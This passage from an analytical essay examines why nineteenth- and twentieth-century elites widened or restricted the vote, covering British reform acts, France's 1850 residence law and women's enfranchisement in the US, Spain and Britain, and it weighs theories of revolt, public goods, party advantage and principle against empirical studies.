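Salisbury wanted single-member districts because they could win the Conservatives seats in cities with a Liberal majority. In a city with two MPs, 11,000 Liberal voters and 9,000 Conservatives, the Liberals would win both seats if everyone had two votes and followed the party. Suppose the city were split into two districts, with 7,000 Liberals and 3,000 Conservatives in the centre, and 4,000 Liberals and 6,000 Conservatives in the suburbs. Each party would then win one seat. The gain depended on Conservatives living near one another, as middle-class families in the new suburbs increasingly did. The boundary commissioners had instructions to consider how people in each area made their living, which tended to keep such suburbs together.

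Single-member districts can help any minority that lives in one place, including Liberals in a Conservative county. Charles Dilke, the Radical who negotiated the details for the Liberals, welcomed them. Radicals and Conservatives could both expect to gain because moderate Liberals stood to lose. The Liberals had often run one moderate and one Radical together in two-member seats, and with a single seat local Liberals would have to choose. Salisbury may also have believed what Conservatives said in public, that it was unfair for large minorities to have no MP. But the forecast of 47 seats was about one party and was made before the decision, and someone concerned only with fairness or fitness would not have needed it.

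### France removes three million voters

In France, conservatives used a threshold to shrink the electorate. The revolution of 1848 had given the vote to all men over 21 who had lived for six months in their commune, the smallest unit of local government. Conservatives won the national election of May 1849, but the radical left did better than they expected, even in parts of the countryside. According to Price's *The French Second Empire*, conservatives began to dread a socialist victory in 1852, and by-election defeats in the spring of 1850 persuaded them to change the rules.

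The constitution ruled out restoring a property qualification, so the law of 31 May 1850 required three years' residence in the commune or the surrounding canton. A man generally had to prove his residence from the local tax rolls. A son who lived with his parents could use their declaration instead, and a worker could use his employer's, but only if he lived on the employer's premises. The law also added to the list of offences for which a man lost his vote.

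According to *Statistique électorale de la France de 1815 à 1877*, an 1881 survey, the number of registered voters fell from 9.9 million to 6.7 million, or by nearly a third. Llavador and Oxoby put the loss at 2.8 million. The drop was much larger in the cities, where workers moved often. Girollet, in *La délimitation de la citoyenneté en Côte-d'Or*, puts it at 60 percent in Paris and at most about 15 percent in the mostly rural department of Côte-d'Or, though the local records are too inconsistent to confirm the second figure.

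The government's case was about fitness to vote. The Spectator, a British weekly, reported that the interior minister, Jules Baroche, told the Assembly that a six-month residence requirement gave too much power to a "floating mass" with no interest in local affairs. But Baroche also promised that the new list of offences would deprive "the factions" of their most active agents. Adolphe Thiers, one of the conservative leaders, gave both kinds of reason too. According to The Spectator, he insisted that the law was aimed at the vagabond rather than the poor man, and called vagabonds the "vile multitude". He also admitted that the bill was partly "the offspring of the two late elections", in which Paris voters had just elected a man who had fought on the barricades in June 1848 and then the socialist novelist Eugène Sue.

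The exemptions are better evidence of the law's purpose than the speeches. Public officials and ministers of religion could vote where they worked however recently they had arrived. If the law had been meant to exclude people without local roots, a newly posted tax inspector or priest would have had to wait three years, like a newly arrived carpenter. One could reply that their positions were evidence of good character. But officials and clergy had also helped the conservatives win in 1849, and a party that wanted only to protect its majority would have written the same exemptions.

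The law was still a clumsy partisan tool, because it also disenfranchised many rural men who had presumably voted conservative. When President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte asked the Assembly to repeal it in November 1851, he claimed that nobody had foreseen the loss of three million voters, and that two-thirds of them were peaceful country people. Bonaparte had good reason to exaggerate the mistake, since he wanted to stay in office and was popular with many of the men who had lost the vote. But most French voters lived in the countryside, so a rule could exclude a larger share of voters in the cities and still remove more men outside them.

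Bonaparte also pointed out that a man did not need to have lived in one commune for three years to judge a candidate for president. This was a good objection to the argument that voters needed local knowledge, and it applied nearly as well to elections for a national assembly.

The Assembly rejected repeal of the law by seven votes. On 2 December Bonaparte seized power, dissolved the Assembly and announced the return of universal male suffrage. The conservatives had passed the law of 1850 to avoid losing the next general election, but no general election was ever held under it. According to the survey of 1881, the law caused much of the public's indifference to the Assembly's fate.

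In 1895 Belgium's parliament copied the three-year rule for local elections. According to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the purpose was again to exclude men whose work forced them to move. Most of these men had only one vote, so excluding them also gave more weight to other men's extra votes.

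## How the new voters actually voted

The Liberals won the general election of 1868, the first after the Conservatives' Reform Act, by more than a hundred seats. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use this defeat to argue that party advantage can't explain the Act. The Conservatives were strong in the counties, where landowners could influence how their tenants voted, but the Act increased the number of voters by 45 percent there and by 145 percent in the boroughs. In their view, this more or less guaranteed that the Conservatives would lose, so a party trying to win votes would not have passed the Act.

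They concede that losing an election does not prove that a party wasn't trying to win it. Their point about the boroughs is stronger, but the Conservatives did not lose seats from extra Liberal votes in towns they were already losing. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 voters in a borough with two MPs are Liberals, and the Act adds 1,500 men, of whom 1,200 are Liberals. The Liberal lead grows from 200 to 1,100, and the party wins the same two seats as before.

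The Conservatives also did worst in places the 1867 Act did not cover. According to McLean, they lost only six seats in England and Wales, while the Liberals swept Scotland and most of Ireland. Ireland's own reform Act barely changed the number of voters, so new voters can't explain the Irish result. A more likely reason is Gladstone's promise to end the official status of the Anglican Church in Ireland, where most people were Catholic.

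### A comparison of 113 boroughs

Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote in Victorian Britain?*, compared boroughs to work out how the new voters voted. The national result can't show this, because much else changed between 1865 and 1868. The Act enlarged some electorates far more than others, so if the new voters favoured the Liberals, the party should have gained most where the electorate grew most.

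The main sample is 113 boroughs in England, Scotland and Wales whose boundaries and number of MPs did not change between 1859 and 1874. Together they had 171 seats. Their average electorate rose from 2,628 in 1865 to 5,715 in 1868, though growth ranged from almost none in some boroughs to about sevenfold in a few.

For each borough, Berlinski and Dewan took the change in some outcome between the two elections, such as the Liberal share of the vote, and related it to the change in the logarithm of the number of registered voters:

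change in outcome = national change + β × change in log(electorate) + remainder

Using logarithms means that a doubling counts the same in a small borough as in a large one. Using changes removes anything permanent about a borough, such as a strong Liberal tradition. The national change is the same everywhere, so it absorbs the general swing to the Liberals. That leaves β, which measures how much more the outcome changed where the electorate grew more. (The estimates below also allow for population growth, since a growing town gains voters without any reform.)

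Suppose the electorate stays the same size in one borough and doubles in another. If the Liberal share rises from 70 to 73 percent in the first and from 55 to 58 percent in the second, the Liberals gain three points in both, so β is zero. If their share in the second borough had risen from 55 to 63 percent instead, the doubling would appear to add five points.

The estimates imply the following for a borough whose electorate doubled. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

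| Outcome | Average in 1865 | Effect of doubling | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per seat | 1.51 | +0.29 | +0.09 to +0.49 |
| Uncontested seats | 37% | −22 points | −40 to −4 |
| Liberal share of seats | 73% | −4 points | −20 to +13 |
| Liberal share of the vote | 63% | +4 points | −5 to +13 |
| Turnout | 73% | −7 points | −14 to +1 |

In an uncontested seat nobody voted, because only one party stood or the parties had agreed to share the seats. These arrangements broke down where the electorate grew most. Nearly all the extra candidates were Liberals, which suggests that the Liberals also expected the new voters to help them. But there is no reliable sign that the Liberals won a larger share of the votes or seats as a result. The vote figures cover only 62 boroughs, because a borough had to be contested in both years to be included.

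Two problems could be hiding a real effect. The number of registered voters is an imperfect measure of how many men the Act entitled to vote, and random errors of this kind push an estimate towards zero. Officials might also have registered fewer men where the Liberals were gaining ground. Berlinski and Dewan therefore used two instruments, the number of voters in 1832 and the population in 1861. Instruments here are quantities that predict how much a borough's electorate would grow and are assumed to affect the change in its election results only through that growth. A populous town with few voters in 1832 had many men left to enfranchise, and both numbers were already fixed by 1867.

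In the instrumented estimates, doubling the electorate cuts uncontested seats by 63 points and adds 0.45 candidates per seat. It also raises the Liberal share of seats by 9 points and of the vote by 15, though neither gain is statistically significant. The range for the vote gain runs from about −7 to +37 points, so a large Liberal advantage can't be ruled out. The assumption behind the instruments is also debatable, because opinion may have moved differently in large towns for reasons unrelated to the franchise.

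Other checks are more reassuring. Before the reform, between 1859 and 1865, Liberal support had not been growing faster in the boroughs whose electorates later grew most. When Berlinski and Dewan included boroughs with new boundaries or a different number of seats, the estimated effect of doubling the electorate on the Liberal vote was 0.3 points, with a range of about −6 to +7. The effect was also close to zero when they compared 1865 with 1874, when the Conservatives won. By then most of the extra candidates were Conservatives, because Disraeli had hired John Gorst to build a national organisation and the party was contesting 63 seats it had previously left to the Liberals. The published version of the study, *The Political Consequences of Franchise Extension* (2011), reaches the same conclusion about Liberal support.

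The new voters may have leaned Liberal, but Conservative MPs may have adapted to win them over. Berlinski and Dewan looked for evidence of this in two votes on abolishing church rates, a local tax that supported the Church of England. Of the 100 borough MPs in their sample who opposed abolition in 1866, 38 abstained in 1867. These 38 were no more likely to come from boroughs whose electorates were about to grow a lot. But this test is weak because the second vote took place on 15 March 1867, three days before Disraeli introduced household suffrage and two months before Hodgkinson's amendment, when nobody could yet foresee the increase.

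### What the boroughs imply about Disraeli

Acemoglu and Robinson's objection depends on the Act having caused the Conservatives' defeat. If the Liberals did no better where the Act added more voters, the Act probably did not cause the defeat, which is then only weak evidence that Disraeli was ignoring his party's interests.

But most of the men the Conservatives enfranchised voted Liberal. The Liberal share of the vote in these boroughs was about 65 percent both before and after the reform. If the old voters did not change their minds, about 65 percent of the new voters must have voted Liberal too.

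The method also can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If voters across the country credited Disraeli with the Act, or credited Gladstone for pushing the issue for years, the effect would be part of the national change.

The study also cannot show what Disraeli wanted. A prediction that household suffrage would do his party little harm in the boroughs would have been about right, but the election results don't show whether he made one.

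### Estimating women's votes without surveys

American women's votes are harder to study than those of British working men, because women made up a similar share of every district. Most states did not count women's ballots separately, and there were no reliable opinion polls until well after 1920. The party totals do not show how women voted either. The Democratic candidate for president got 9.1 million votes in both 1916 and 1920, while the Republican vote rose from 8.5 million to 16.1 million. Millions of new women voters may have chosen the Republican, or many Democratic men may have switched parties and been replaced by Democratic women.

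Corder and Wolbrecht (2016), in *Counting Women's Ballots*, estimated how women voted in ten states at the five presidential elections from 1920 to 1936. They used ecological inference, which means working out how groups behaved from totals for whole areas. If *p* is women's share of the adults in a county, and *w* and *m* are the turnout rates of women and men, then total turnout is

*T* = *pw* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

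The census gives *p* and the election returns give *T*, but *w* and *m* are both unknown. In a county with 1,000 women, 1,000 men and 1,100 ballots, anywhere from 100 to 1,000 women could have voted. Corder and Wolbrecht assumed that men voted at a higher rate than women, as they did in every American place the two knew of with separate figures for each sex. Under that assumption, fewer than 550 women voted. Combining many counties in a statistical model narrows the range further.

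This method can mislead because counties differ in other ways. If counties with more women vote more Republican, the women may be Republicans, or the counties may contain more towns where both sexes are Republican. The second explanation is especially hard to rule out for women because their share of the population varies so little. Illinois counted men's and women's ballots separately in 1916 and 1920, so Corder and Wolbrecht could compare their estimates with real figures there, and they report that the method was accurate. But it can't distinguish between women of different classes or races.

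### Where women voted and for whom

In 1920 more than 55 percent of women voted in Kentucky, where the parties were closely matched, but fewer than 5 percent did in Virginia, where Democrats dominated and a poll tax discouraged voting. According to WVXU (2020), men's turnout exceeded women's by 24 points in Missouri, the smallest gap among ten states, and by 40 points in Massachusetts and Connecticut. Corder and Wolbrecht found that competition raised turnout more among women than among men, and that restrictive voting laws also lowered it more among women. In Norway, which recorded turnout by sex after women gained the vote, the gap was also smallest in closely fought districts, at least until the country adopted proportional representation.

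This partly supports Teele's idea that competitive parties could hope to mobilise women. It also means a party could not safely predict what women would do from a place with different rules or weaker competition.

Corder and Wolbrecht found that in the first elections women were more Republican than men in the Midwest, where the Republicans were already dominant, but they did not find this across the country. In 1924 women were no more likely than men to support Robert La Follette, the Progressive candidate for president, and in a few states they were less likely to. Women seem to have favoured whichever party was already strong in their state, perhaps because it had the best organisation for reaching them. Many observers had expected them to be natural Progressives, or to have weak party loyalties.

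If women generally favored the leading party more than men did, enfranchising them would have been a poor way to rescue a losing party. Suppose a party trails by 480 votes to 520 among men, and women divide 460 to 540. With women voting, the party trails by 940 to 1,060, so the gap grows from 40 votes to 120. However, the evidence comes from states where one party was well ahead, and it may not apply where the parties were close.

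McConnaughy's doubts about women as a voting bloc look fairly well founded at the national level. Husbands and wives often voted alike, though wives weren't necessarily following orders, since couples usually shared a class, religion and neighbourhood. By the 1930s women were an important source of new votes for the Democrats. Corder and Wolbrecht estimate that the party's gains in the ten states by 1936 included about 1.5 million women and 1.5 million men. No politician could have forecast this in 1920, because it resulted from the Depression.

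### Conservative incumbents and the suffrage movement

Women could also affect elections without favouring either party. In *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups* (2021), Mona Morgan-Collins asks whether they voted against members of Congress who opposed progressive laws, such as those on child welfare and working conditions. Both parties had progressives and conservatives, so this effect might not appear in party totals.

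The Nineteenth Amendment is useful for studying how women voted because it applied to every state, including those whose politicians had opposed it, so legislators could not adopt it only where they expected to benefit. Morgan-Collins compared counties by the share of adults who were women, and measured how the vote for the sitting member's party changed between 1918 and 1920. The comparison also took account of how progressive the member's voting record was and how strong the state's suffrage organisation had been.

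Where these organisations were strongest, conservative incumbents lost more support in counties with more women. This effect held for members of both parties and lasted until at least the next election. It was particularly clear for members who had opposed creating the federal Women's Bureau or increasing pensions for veterans and their dependants. It did not appear where the movement was weaker. Morgan-Collins argues that suffragists had taught women what they had in common, told them how their representatives voted and encouraged them to register.

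It is a plausible explanation, and placebo tests and the separate Illinois figures support the method. But the line between strong and weak movements is a reason for caution, because Morgan-Collins tried several cut-offs and used the first that gave large and significant results. This raises the risk that the pattern is due to chance. States with strong suffrage movements may also have been states where women already had more education or more experience of organising.

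If the finding holds, suffragists could carry out at least some of their threats. In some states they could hurt legislators at the polls over their records, although they could not deliver women's votes to a party. This fits the argument that politicians wanted credit with future voters better than the argument that they wanted a loyal bloc.

An earlier paper, Morgan Collins's *Votes For and By Women*, reported that Republicans gained more in the 1920 congressional elections in counties with more women, except in Southern counties with large Black populations. This is hard to reconcile with Corder and Wolbrecht's finding that women were not more Republican nationwide. The two studies cover different offices and use different methods, and a small difference in how they separate women's votes from men's could change the result.

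### Did women give Spain's right the election of 1933?

Spanish women first voted in a general election in November 1933, two years after Victoria Kent had warned that they might turn against the Republic. The Catholic right became the largest force in parliament, and the Socialists lost about half their seats. Many on the left blamed women, and especially Clara Campoamor, who had won them the vote. (Campoamor lost her own seat too.)

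Another explanation is the electoral system, which gave a large majority of each district's seats to the leading list, so alliances mattered a great deal. Republicans and Socialists had mostly run together in 1931 but mostly ran separately in 1933. In a ten-seat district where the leading list gets eight seats, a united left with 55 percent of the vote would win those eight against a right with 45 percent. If the left split into lists with 30 and 25 percent, the right would win the eight seats without any voter changing sides. Many anarchists also refused to vote.

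The government showed signs of trouble before women voted. In September 1933 its candidates did badly when town councillors voted for regional members of a new constitutional court. Men alone had elected most of those councillors in 1931.

Women voted again in February 1936, and a reunited left won. That makes it difficult to argue that women's suffrage doomed the Republic's parties, but it does not show that women voted like men. Women could have voted more conservatively than men in both elections and still been on the losing side in the second. The official returns don't record men's votes separately, so they can't show whether women decided the 1933 result.

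### Did young women cost Baldwin the election of 1929?

Stanley Baldwin's Conservatives lost office in May 1929, a year after giving the vote to women in their twenties. Their share of the vote fell from about 47 percent in 1924 to about 38 percent, and their seats fell from 412 to 260. The "flapper vote", which some of Baldwin's ministers had feared, was easy to blame for the defeat.

This can't be the whole explanation. The reform added about five million women to an electorate that now numbered about 29 million, or roughly 17 percent of the total. Suppose they turned out at the same rate as everyone else, and everyone else voted as people had in 1924. Even if none of the new women had supported the Conservatives, the party would have got 83 percent of its 1924 share of 47 percent, or 39 percent. It got slightly less, so it must have lost support among other voters as well.

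Some of those voters probably went to the Liberals, who ran over 500 candidates, up from about 340 in 1924. The Liberal share of the vote rose by about six points. In many places, voters who disliked Labour could now choose a Liberal candidate, which they could not do in 1924.

The new women voters could still have affected which party came first. Labour won 287 seats, and the Conservatives would have been the largest party if they had taken 14 of them. With so many close three-way contests, even a slight preference for Labour among young women might have been enough. But leaving the law alone would not necessarily have kept those seats Conservative, since breaking Baldwin's promise could also have lost the party votes. In 1931 the Conservatives won a landslide under the same franchise.

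### Mistaken forecasts can still change the law

How people voted after a reform can show whether a forecast was right, but not whether it influenced the reform. Forecasts that politicians acted on include some that proved accurate, some that proved wrong and some that nobody ever tested:

| Forecast | What happened | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Black men will vote Republican (Republicans, 1869) | They overwhelmingly did, where they could vote safely | Helped to pass the Fifteenth Amendment |
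| The boroughs will gain only about 300,000 voters (Disraeli, 1867) | They gained more than twice as many | Reassured Conservatives who feared a wide franchise |
| A limited bill will add mostly Conservative women (Lloyd George, 1911) | The bill failed, so nobody found out | Strengthened Liberal resistance to the bill |
| Women may vote to destroy the Republic (Kent, 1931) | The right won in 1933 and the left in 1936 | Won over many deputies, but not enough to delay the vote |

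Disraeli's mistaken figure made reform easier. More Conservative MPs might have rebelled if they had believed Lord Cranborne's warning that the number would be far higher.

The accuracy of a forecast matters more when the politicians making it had good evidence. Illinois counted women's votes for president separately in 1916. Corder and Wolbrecht recount that the *New York Times* concluded that women there had voted as men did and had only made the Republican majority larger. Members of Congress could have read this before they voted on the Nineteenth Amendment in 1919, and it gave neither party much reason to expect a national advantage from women's votes. Yet in September 1920 the *Boston Globe* was still reporting that politicians in both parties were losing sleep over how women would vote.

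## Rival explanations: revolt, public spending and principle

A government may pass a reform that it knows will lose it votes if refusing looks more dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is the main reason Western elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century. Their model has no parties, only a rich elite with a single interest and a poor majority that can occasionally overthrow it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited their paper when it explained why it had awarded them and Simon Johnson that year's Nobel prize in economics.

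### Why the elite can't just pay

An elite facing a revolt would lose less by taxing itself and handing out the money than by sharing power. But once the threat passes, it has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this. The vote lets them set taxes themselves, even when revolt is unlikely.

The argument depends on how often the threat of revolution returns. Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year. Taxes and transfers could raise this to 15, which is what poor voters would choose in a democracy. A successful revolution would bring 12 a year, because the fighting destroys much of what there is to share. Revolution is possible only in dangerous years, when the poor are organised. The chance that any future year is dangerous is *q*. If people value each year's income at 90 percent of the same income a year earlier, an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today.

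| What happens in a dangerous year | Worth to a poor person |
|---|---|
| The elite does nothing | 100 |
| The elite pays transfers, now and in any later dangerous year | 105 + 45*q* |
| The poor revolt | 120 |
| The elite gives them the vote | 150 |

If one year in ten is dangerous, the elite's promise of transfers is worth 109.5 to the poor, who would rather revolt, and only the vote will stop them. If every other year is dangerous, the promise is worth 127.5 and they accept it. The elite prefers transfers when they work because it can stop paying them in quiet years, so in this example it gives up power only if *q* is below a third.

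In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the more often the poor can threaten a revolt, the less likely they are to get the vote. They use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got democracy. *Conquered or Granted?* objects that Germany had introduced a broad male suffrage at unification, and cites the economic historian Peter Lindert's finding that Bismarck's insurance schemes redistributed very little. On that reading, German workers got the vote but hardly any money, which is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the vote meant little because parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled rural voting. That may be right, but then their theory is about power rather than suffrage, and a study that counts voters can test it only roughly.

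The simple version of the model does not easily explain partial reforms, such as Britain's in 1832 and 1867. If the new voters are still outnumbered, they can't set taxes, so the reform doesn't commit the elite to anything. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for reform in several steps. It probably would, but an elite that admits one group to help it resist another is making much the same calculation as a party seeking votes.

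They also assume that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. Two years after the revolution of 1848, French conservatives passed a law that took it from three million men. The law helped to discredit the conservatives, which gives some support to Acemoglu and Robinson's view that disfranchisement harms those who impose it, but the men who lost the vote had still relied on a promise that was not kept.

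### Revolutions abroad as a measure of fear

A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, counted revolutions in other countries instead. They reasoned that a revolution in Paris encourages radicals in Copenhagen and alarms the king. In 1848 the Danish king promised reform to a crowd outside his palace less than four weeks after the revolution in Paris began.

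They list 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and base their main results on 16 major ones. An event counts if rival armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of a state for at least a month.

One part of the study follows the share of adults with the vote in twelve Western European countries, looking only at men until women could vote too. It compares each year's share with the number of revolutions elsewhere that year. The comparison allows for the previous year's share, lasting differences between countries, shocks common to all of them in each two-year period, and influences such as income, education and war. An extra revolution somewhere in Europe goes with a rise of 1.9 percentage points. (Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of around 30 points, but that figure describes a Europe with one more revolution every year, rather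 than the lasting effect of a single one.)

The other part looks at when countries passed reforms. An extra revolution raises the odds of a reform that year by 75 percent, which would raise a 4 percent chance to just under 7 percent. A broader sample of up to 21 countries, including several in southern and eastern Europe, gives smaller effects in the same direction.

The main difficulty is separating the effect of a revolution in Paris from that of anything else that affected the whole continent in the same year, such as a wave of liberal ideas. Aidt and Jensen therefore gave more weight to revolutions in nearby capitals, and found that closer countries responded more. When they also controlled for everything that countries shared in a given year, the estimate fell only slightly, from 1.18 to 1.03, but became much less certain.

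They tested the influence of ideas more directly by counting each country's prominent liberal writers, both those who lived there and those who had gone abroad. Neither count had a clear effect on the suffrage, and the estimated effect of revolutions remained. However, a count of writers is a crude measure of what legislators believed.

Evidence on inequality is also a weak test of the revolt theory, because the theory can accommodate opposite results. Aidt and Jensen found that more equal countries responded more strongly to revolutions abroad, which they attribute to elites having less to fear from democracy where incomes are closer together. In Acemoglu and Robinson's original model, by contrast, which leaves out repression, high inequality makes it harder for elites to avoid extending the vote.

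The study also provides little evidence about Britain after 1832. Parliament passed its next two large reforms in 1867 and 1884, and no major revolution took place abroad in either year. The Speaker's conference recommended the main terms of the 1918 reform in January 1917, before the Russian Revolution began.

Aidt and Jensen concede that foreign revolutions may have promoted suffrage reform by strengthening reformers within a divided elite, who could warn their opponents of the consequences of refusing reform. If so, foreign revolutions mattered partly because reformers could use them against their opponents in the kind of contest that parties fight.

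### The riots of 1830 and the Reform Act of 1832

Earl Grey, the prime minister during Britain's first great reform, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Before 1832 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Grey's Whigs, an aristocratic party that favoured limited reform, took office in November 1830. On 22 March 1831 their bill survived a vote in the Commons by 302 to 301, and Grey asked the king for a general election, hoping for a safer majority.

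Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. These were called the Swing riots, after the mythical Captain Swing whose name was signed on threatening letters. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of the riots and counted how many were within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies.

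The riots are useful for testing whether unrest increased support for reform because their causes were mostly unrelated to reform. A royal commission in 1834 attributed 300 of the 410 cases it examined to low wages and unemployment. If reformers had organised the riots, they would probably have done so where reform was already popular, and the riots would seem to have caused support that already existed.

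Aidt and Franck compared the number of riots near a constituency with the share of its seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won in 1831, controlling for its 1826 vote, economy, voting rules and the power of local patrons. Each additional riot was associated with a share 0.47 percentage points higher (standard error 0.18). Support for reform, measured by this share, would therefore be about five percentage points higher in a constituency with twelve nearby riots than in one with a single riot.

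In the average constituency, the reformers' share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of the increase, but they also calculate that the riots raised the share to 48.1 percent, which is closer to two-fifths of it. Other methods give estimates two to five times as large. One of these methods predicts the number of riots from a constituency's travelling distance to the Kent village where they began.

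The number of riots near a constituency does not predict how it voted in the 1830 election, which was held before the riots spread. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference to the 1831 vote, so voters seem to have reacted to nearby riots.

This is good evidence that fear of revolt influenced people who already had political power. But it led them to elect a different party, the Whigs, who had wanted reform long before the riots. The Whigs acted partly from conviction and partly because they expected the property owners they enfranchised to support them.

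The Act also fits the commitment argument less well than Grey's remark suggests, because the rioters did not get the vote. Troops put down the riots, and the Act admitted householders in the boroughs with property worth £10 a year and men in the counties who rented land for £50 a year. The electorate grew to about 4 to 6 percent of the population. A labourer who had rioted in 1830 had no more control over taxes in 1833. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped to separate radical leaders from the poor people who might follow them. That could plausibly explain a narrow reform, but it differs from promising the poor a share of future income.

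MPs seem to have reacted differently from voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part in the Commons vote of 22 March 1831. Violence in towns had some influence, while violence in the countryside did not. Some MPs also acted out of expedience, especially in counties that would gain seats. In an earlier study, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, they found that the threat of revolution may have won over reluctant Whigs but affected Tories differently. The majority was one, so almost any of these influences could have decided the result, and the vote can't show which mattered most.

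If the Act was meant to calm people down, the effect did not last. Within a few years the Chartist movement was demanding the vote for all men. *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* (2025) examines how local activism in England and Wales responded to the changes the Act made. This matters for the theory of revolt because a concession that encourages activists secures less peace than the elite expected.

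### Class and sex in a worldwide comparison

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* records which groups could vote in each country and year worldwide. It estimates what made extensions of the suffrage more likely, separately for extensions by class and extensions to women. It excludes reforms that took the vote away, which raise different theoretical questions.

Przeworski's contrast between revolutionary threats behind the first kind and electoral considerations behind the second rests on what politicians said as well as on the statistics, according to *Conquered or Granted?*. The size of a country's army never made a difference, which counts against the idea that governments gave men the vote in exchange for military service. (Aidt and Jensen found that being at war went with a rise of three or four points in the share of people who could vote, but they found no clear effect of war on the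 timing of reforms.)

Aidt and Jensen point out that Przeworski tested the effect of unrest only for the years after the First World War, and relied mainly on simple correlations between unrest and reform to keep as many cases as possible. Most Western European countries had already enfranchised nearly all men by then. The statistical evidence is therefore weakest for the nineteenth-century reforms that Acemoglu and Robinson set out to explain.

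The result for women is easier to believe because it agrees with detailed evidence from countries such as France and Belgium, where parties argued openly over whom women would support. Acemoglu and Robinson also exclude women from their theory, arguing that women's votes had little effect on redistribution from rich to poor, but they attribute women's suffrage to changing social values rather than elections. Neither account gives much of a role to the women who campaigned. DuBois, in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, objects to saying that governments "granted" women the vote, because in the overwhelming majority of cases a women's movement had demanded it first.

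### An elite that wants more voters for its own sake

Lizzeri and Persico argue that politicians can win over a small electorate by doing favours for particular voters, but that this becomes too expensive with a larger electorate. Their explanation of reform doesn't require a threat of revolt or a party that expects to gain.

Suppose a government has 100 to spend and ten people can vote. Each of the two parties can promise to divide the money among some voters or to build a water supply worth 12 to each voter. A party needs six votes to win. If one party promises water, the other can win by offering six voters 16 each. When both parties promise money, the average voter gets 10, and nobody knows beforehand who will get more.

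If twenty people can vote, a party needs eleven votes, and 100 shared among eleven people is about 9 each. The water supply is worth 12 to every voter, so both parties now promise it instead of favours. Each of the ten original voters is better off on average. Neither party gains, because each still has an even chance of winning.

The example depends on water being valuable enough. If it were worth only 8, favours would still win with twenty voters, and the original ten would have to share them with ten more people. This could help to explain why reform came in the nineteenth century, as crowded towns made sanitation more valuable. The example also depends on voters not knowing who will get the favours. Someone who was always among the six recipients would oppose the reform, and so would a landowner who controlled a borough's seats.

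If Lizzeri and Persico are right, reform should bring more public goods without moving much money from rich to poor. Spending on public health did rise after Britain's reforms, and Lizzeri and Persico, as quoted by Przeworski, found no sign of a large redistribution from the elite to the newly enfranchised. Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise that British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927. But the pensions, minimum wages and social insurance they cite came between 1906 and 1914, some forty years after the Act of 1867.

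The broader European evidence is mixed. *Democratization and the Size of Government*, a study of Western Europe from 1820 to 1913, found that a wider franchise was associated with higher public spending per person. Tax revenue per person was lowest at intermediate levels of suffrage, but the franchise may not have caused this pattern. As *Conquered or Granted?* points out, a reform did not necessarily cause the rise in spending that followed it. Such a rise is even weaker evidence of what legislators wanted.

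MPs' public statements may be more useful for testing this explanation than for testing partisan calculation, because MPs had good reason to hide a hope of winning seats but not a hope of cleaner water or less corruption. If many MPs supported reform for Lizzeri and Persico's reasons, their speeches should mention those reasons often. Some opponents clearly expected something else. Lord Elcho, a leading Adullamite, thought that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich" (quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson).

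### How to recognise sincere principle

Legislators may also have widened the franchise because they came to think excluding people was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread through Europe by the early decades of the century, yet the elites of Germany and Sweden acted on them long after those of Britain and France. This is a good argument against the view that legislators acted soon after encountering these ideas, but it is weaker if convictions spread slowly, as older members retire and younger ones replace them.

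In *Democratizing from Within*, Basu, Boix and colleagues use Commons votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1928 to study how the British elite's views on democracy changed. MPs who voted differently over time may have changed their minds, but if the change came from new MPs, the explanation has to start with the voters who chose them.

Researchers can separate belief from interest only by studying legislators for whom the two conflict. Suppose a reform would help 100 MPs at the next election and would probably unseat another 100. If MPs care only about their seats, the first group votes yes and the second votes no. If they care only about principle and hold similar beliefs, support should be about equal in both groups. If 80 of the MPs who would benefit and 30 of those at risk vote yes, interest has made a large difference, but 50 MPs (20 in the first group and 30 in the second) have still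 voted against their own electoral interest.

Those 50 may have had other motives. Their leaders may have promised some of them safer seats, or they may have trusted the upper house to kill the bill. Their votes would be stronger evidence of principle if they had said beforehand that they expected to lose by the reform, and then voted for it when their votes would count. Many of Spain's Socialists came close to this when they voted for women's suffrage in 1931, in an assembly whose decision was final. The American Republicans who made Nebraska enfranchise its few Black men are another example, though they gave up less.

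Beliefs could also lead politicians to oppose reform even when it served their interests. Prominent Catholic deputies in France and many British Conservatives opposed women's suffrage bills that would probably have helped their own side. A fair test of principle has to count these opponents as well as the people whose principles later generations admire.

### When unrest forces reform and parties write it

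The explanations lead to different expectations about timing, support and results:

| Explanation | When reform comes | Who gets the vote | Who supports it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | During a rare surge of unrest | People who could revolt | Most of the elite, in any party | Redistribution of income |
| Better public spending | When public goods become more valuable | Enough people to make favours too expensive | Voters and politicians who can't rely on favours | More public goods, little redistribution |
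| Party advantage | When a party able to pass it fears losing | People likely to support that party | The party that expects to gain | Seats or policies that suit it |
| Principle | When enough legislators believe in it | Everyone who meets the stated standard | Some legislators who expect to lose by it | No particular change in policy |

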